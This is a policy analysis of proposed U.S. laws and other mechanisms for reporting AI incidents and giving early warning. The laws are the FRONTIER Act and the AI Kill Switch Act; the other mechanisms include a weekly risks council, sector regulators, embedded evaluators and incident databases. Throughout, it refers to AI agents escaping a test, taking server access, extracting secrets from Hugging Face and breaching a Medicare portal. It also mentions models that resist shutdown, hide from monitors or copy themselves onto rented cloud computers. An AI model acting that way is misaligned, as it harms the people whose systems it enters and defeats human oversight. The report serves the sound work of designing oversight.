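U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, borrows California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes some of the conditions. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, and so would any loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it had occurred. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.

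The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the other bill. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would also require them to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. Its damage threshold is ten deaths or $100 million, well below California's, and it also covers models that resist shutdown, hide their actions from monitors or pursue goals nobody intended. But it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

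| Case | Report under the FRONTIER Act? | Report under the AI Kill Switch Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably, as loss of control | Probably not, because the agents were taking a test |
| Medicare portal | Probably, as loss of control | Depends on whether the agent's run was "structured testing" |
| Psychological harm | No | Only if at least ten deaths could be traced to unintended conduct |
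| Junior hiring | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No incident report, but a risk report when partners first got the model | No |
| Agents built from free parts | Usually not, because the models are too small | No, unless a very large hosting company runs them |

The first two answers for the FRONTIER Act assume that the models took more than 10^26 operations to train, since the bill does not cover smaller models. They also assume a broad reading of "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

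The exclusion for testing is a serious flaw in the Kill Switch Act, because it would have given OpenAI's lawyers a fair case for not reporting the largest known break-in by AI agents. Lieu could argue that testers need freedom to provoke bad behaviour, and that a test ends once agents leave the test environment. The bill supports that reading by defining red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", but it attaches no such condition to "other structured testing".

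The FRONTIER Act does much better on timing. If OpenAI's staff knew enough on 5 July, when they found that someone had taken administrator rights on the package server, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. But the government could not have ordered OpenAI to stop. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill sets the threshold for harm as high as California does.

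The bill would also have helped with Mythos Preview. A developer that gave outsiders confidential access to a model for security reasons could delay publishing its risk report if it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the day they got access. Anthropic's partners had the model for several weeks before 7 April, so the government would have had a written assessment that much earlier. The assessment would have had to cover help with "cyber" weapons, which California's list of weapons omits.

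In exchange, the bill would override state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI. Trahan's office says the bill targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, argued in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that one clear standard is better than fifty different ones. The exchange looks favourable for incident reporting, because the federal definition is wider than the state ones and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and sue over violations. Laws that protect minors and rules on how people use AI would stay in force.

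The override also has drawbacks. New York's new office would lose the option of adding reporting requirements by regulation. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting channel, so if the override took effect immediately, there could be up to six months with no working reporting requirement at either the state or federal level. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill directs the Under Secretary to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The confidential channel would accept an employee's report, but the employee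 would have no special protection against dismissal.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) mentions dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. By 17 September, eleven had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the same week that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

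### A weekly council

Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a republished opinion piece by the person who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, evidently Jen Easterly, proposes an AI risks council that would need no new agency or law. Technical leaders from the developers would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight models and foreign developers. They would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind these signals was, and what the government should do if it were true.

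Each meeting would produce a classified assessment listing the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and the steps to take. It would go to one White House official, who could order tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. CISA had already brought competing companies together in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which Easterly calls imperfect but useful, but it had no regular meeting schedule and no one required to make a decision.

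This design would rightly treat a new ability such as Mythos Preview's as seriously as a break-in, and it would put one named person in charge of the response. Officials could also compare weak signals from several companies, which no single developer can do.

But the council would know only what its members shared. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board in early July, so they could not have told the council about it. No labour or health officials would attend, so the council would not cover two of the six cases. A group that has to imagine the worst plausible story every week will also usually find one, and the official who reads fifty a year may stop paying attention.

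A body without a statute is also easy to close. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, was created under an executive order. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, during an inquiry. Existing offices have little capacity to spare. According to Lawfare, Trump's budget would keep the National Cyber Director's office at 85 staff while cutting its funding by $3 million. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump formed about a month after the proposal appeared, has some of the right members, but it is working on a 120-day study and has no known weekly duty to assess warnings.

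### Regulators and government AI institutes

Sector regulators know what is normal in their field, and many can order a company to act. In April, bank supervisors called the banks together without needing new powers. A labour ministry is the obvious body to review payroll data, and a health ministry to review figures on suicidal chatbot users. But regulators depend on others for knowledge of the models. The Federal Reserve, for example, went months without access to Mythos Preview. Some affected groups, such as volunteer software maintainers, have no regulator.

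A government AI institute could supply that knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute did more for early warning in 2026 than any regulator, by counting agent tools and testing Mythos Preview. Companies may also tell an institute more if it can't fine them, for the same reason that pilots report to NASA. But companies mostly decide what access to give, and an institute can't make another department listen. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach only nine days after OpenAI's email.

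Some proposals combine the two. An article in Independent Australia suggests that the country's AI Safety Institute keep a register of near misses, publish recurring lessons and alert regulators to patterns that cross sectors, while each regulator sets the reporting threshold for its own field. In 2024, Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed a similar central function for Britain that could eventually collect reports from every regulator. This division of work seems sensible, but a central collector can only notice patterns in what regulators send it. Like the Financial Stability Oversight Council, it may also struggle to get anyone to act on those patterns.

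The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review led from Beijing with foreign contributors, found that fewer than 30 per cent of 24 countries, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review relied on public information up to 31 August, so it does not cover the American reporting channels opened in October.

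### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator working inside the company could notice what staff overlook. The engineers on call on 27 June had a test to keep running, which gave them a reason to dismiss the alert that an evaluator would not have had. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

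The weak point of relying on evaluators for early warning is their independence. Wijk and colleagues admitted after the Hugging Face investigation that their need for good relations with AI companies had influenced some of their editing. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to call a regulator about ambiguous signs, which are the ones that matter for early warning.

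The FRONTIER Act would make part of this a legal requirement. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to people, systems and unredacted records. The organisation would send reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit them first. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill sets no such deadline for anything smaller, so a sign like the one on 27 June might go unreported until the next half-yearly report. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, although the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether these organisations were independent of the industry.

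### Databases, risk registers and a channel to China

Public databases are the cheapest option. The AI Incident Database collects reported AI failures, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. Nine of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues used had entries in the AI Incident Database, including the agent whose operator nobody could identify. An official in a small country can search these databases for free. But the entries come mostly from information that is already public, so the databases rarely give advance warning. The sightings at OpenAI in May, for example, could not have appeared in one. Incident counts are also a poor guide to trends, because they rise when journalists take more interest.

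A national risk register is a government's list of dangers, ranked by likelihood and impact. Getting a risk onto the list can bring money and a responsible department. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the assessment behind Britain's register leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The assessment treats AI as a slow influence on other risks rather than as a possible emergency.

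For the cases here, the two-year limit matters less than the need to estimate a likelihood. The Hugging Face breach developed in about eight weeks, but nobody in 2024 could have given a defensible probability that it would happen. The limit matters more for slow changes such as the gap in young people's employment, which took more than three years to reach its present size. Even a correct entry may not help much. An influenza pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not anticipate a virus that people spread before they feel ill.

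Some warnings have to pass between rival countries. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, officials there might have mistaken a runaway test for an American attack, and Washington could have used such a channel to correct them.

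But Washington can pass on only what it knows, so such a channel depends on fast reporting at home, which in the United States is so far only voluntary. A friendly government waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare breach, and an American company would have more to fear from admitting that its agent is inside a Chinese network. Each side would also have to believe the other's claim that nobody had ordered the attack.

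### The case against wider reporting

More reporting costs money, and many reports would reveal nothing useful. If there were 1,000 escapes over the three summer months, in line with some company researchers' guesses, that would be about 330 a month. NASA's aviation system handles more than 25 times as many reports, but an AI incident can take far longer to understand. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent a combined 18 working days at OpenAI. At that rate, investigating 330 cases a month would take about 300 people working full time. An agency would have to dismiss most reports after a quick look, and would sometimes dismiss one that needed investigation.

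False alarms also do harm. An early warning about a model can drive away its developer's customers, and a bank that hears about ten dangerous models a year may not hurry to patch its systems after the eleventh. The opinion piece on the weekly council cites only warnings that preceded disasters, namely the attacks of September 2001, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. To judge how seriously officials should have taken them, one would also need to know how many similar memos were not followed by a disaster, and nobody keeps a record of those.

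Vague duties can take years to come into force. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours, but left CISA to define which companies and attacks it covered. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, so the duty had not begun more than three and a half years after the vote. The undefined "loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act and the word "significant" in the federal definition of a control incident could cause similar delays. This is a reason to write a few plain triggers into the law itself, such as an agent running commands on someone else's computer, even if they miss some cases.

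The most damaging objection is that governments often fail to act on the warnings they already have. The FAA, for example, had years of data on near-collisions over Washington. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats what happens after a report as one of seven basic choices in building a reporting system, yet most of the proposals here specify who files a report in much more detail than who has to respond to it. But governments also make bad decisions when warnings come late. The Institute for Law & AI criticises a case in which the US government, apparently caught by surprise, improvised a heavy-handed response from legal powers that nobody had designed for frontier AI.

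Mengesha and colleagues propose that officials plan their response to a scenario in advance. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal power would that agency use? Officials can settle these questions without forecasting how likely the scenario is. In a small trial, the team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against a range of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail. At most two people rated each capability, and the team does not put much weight on the exact results. But a government could run the same exercise on the Hugging Face timeline to find out whether any official would have taken a call on 27 June and could have had the test stopped.
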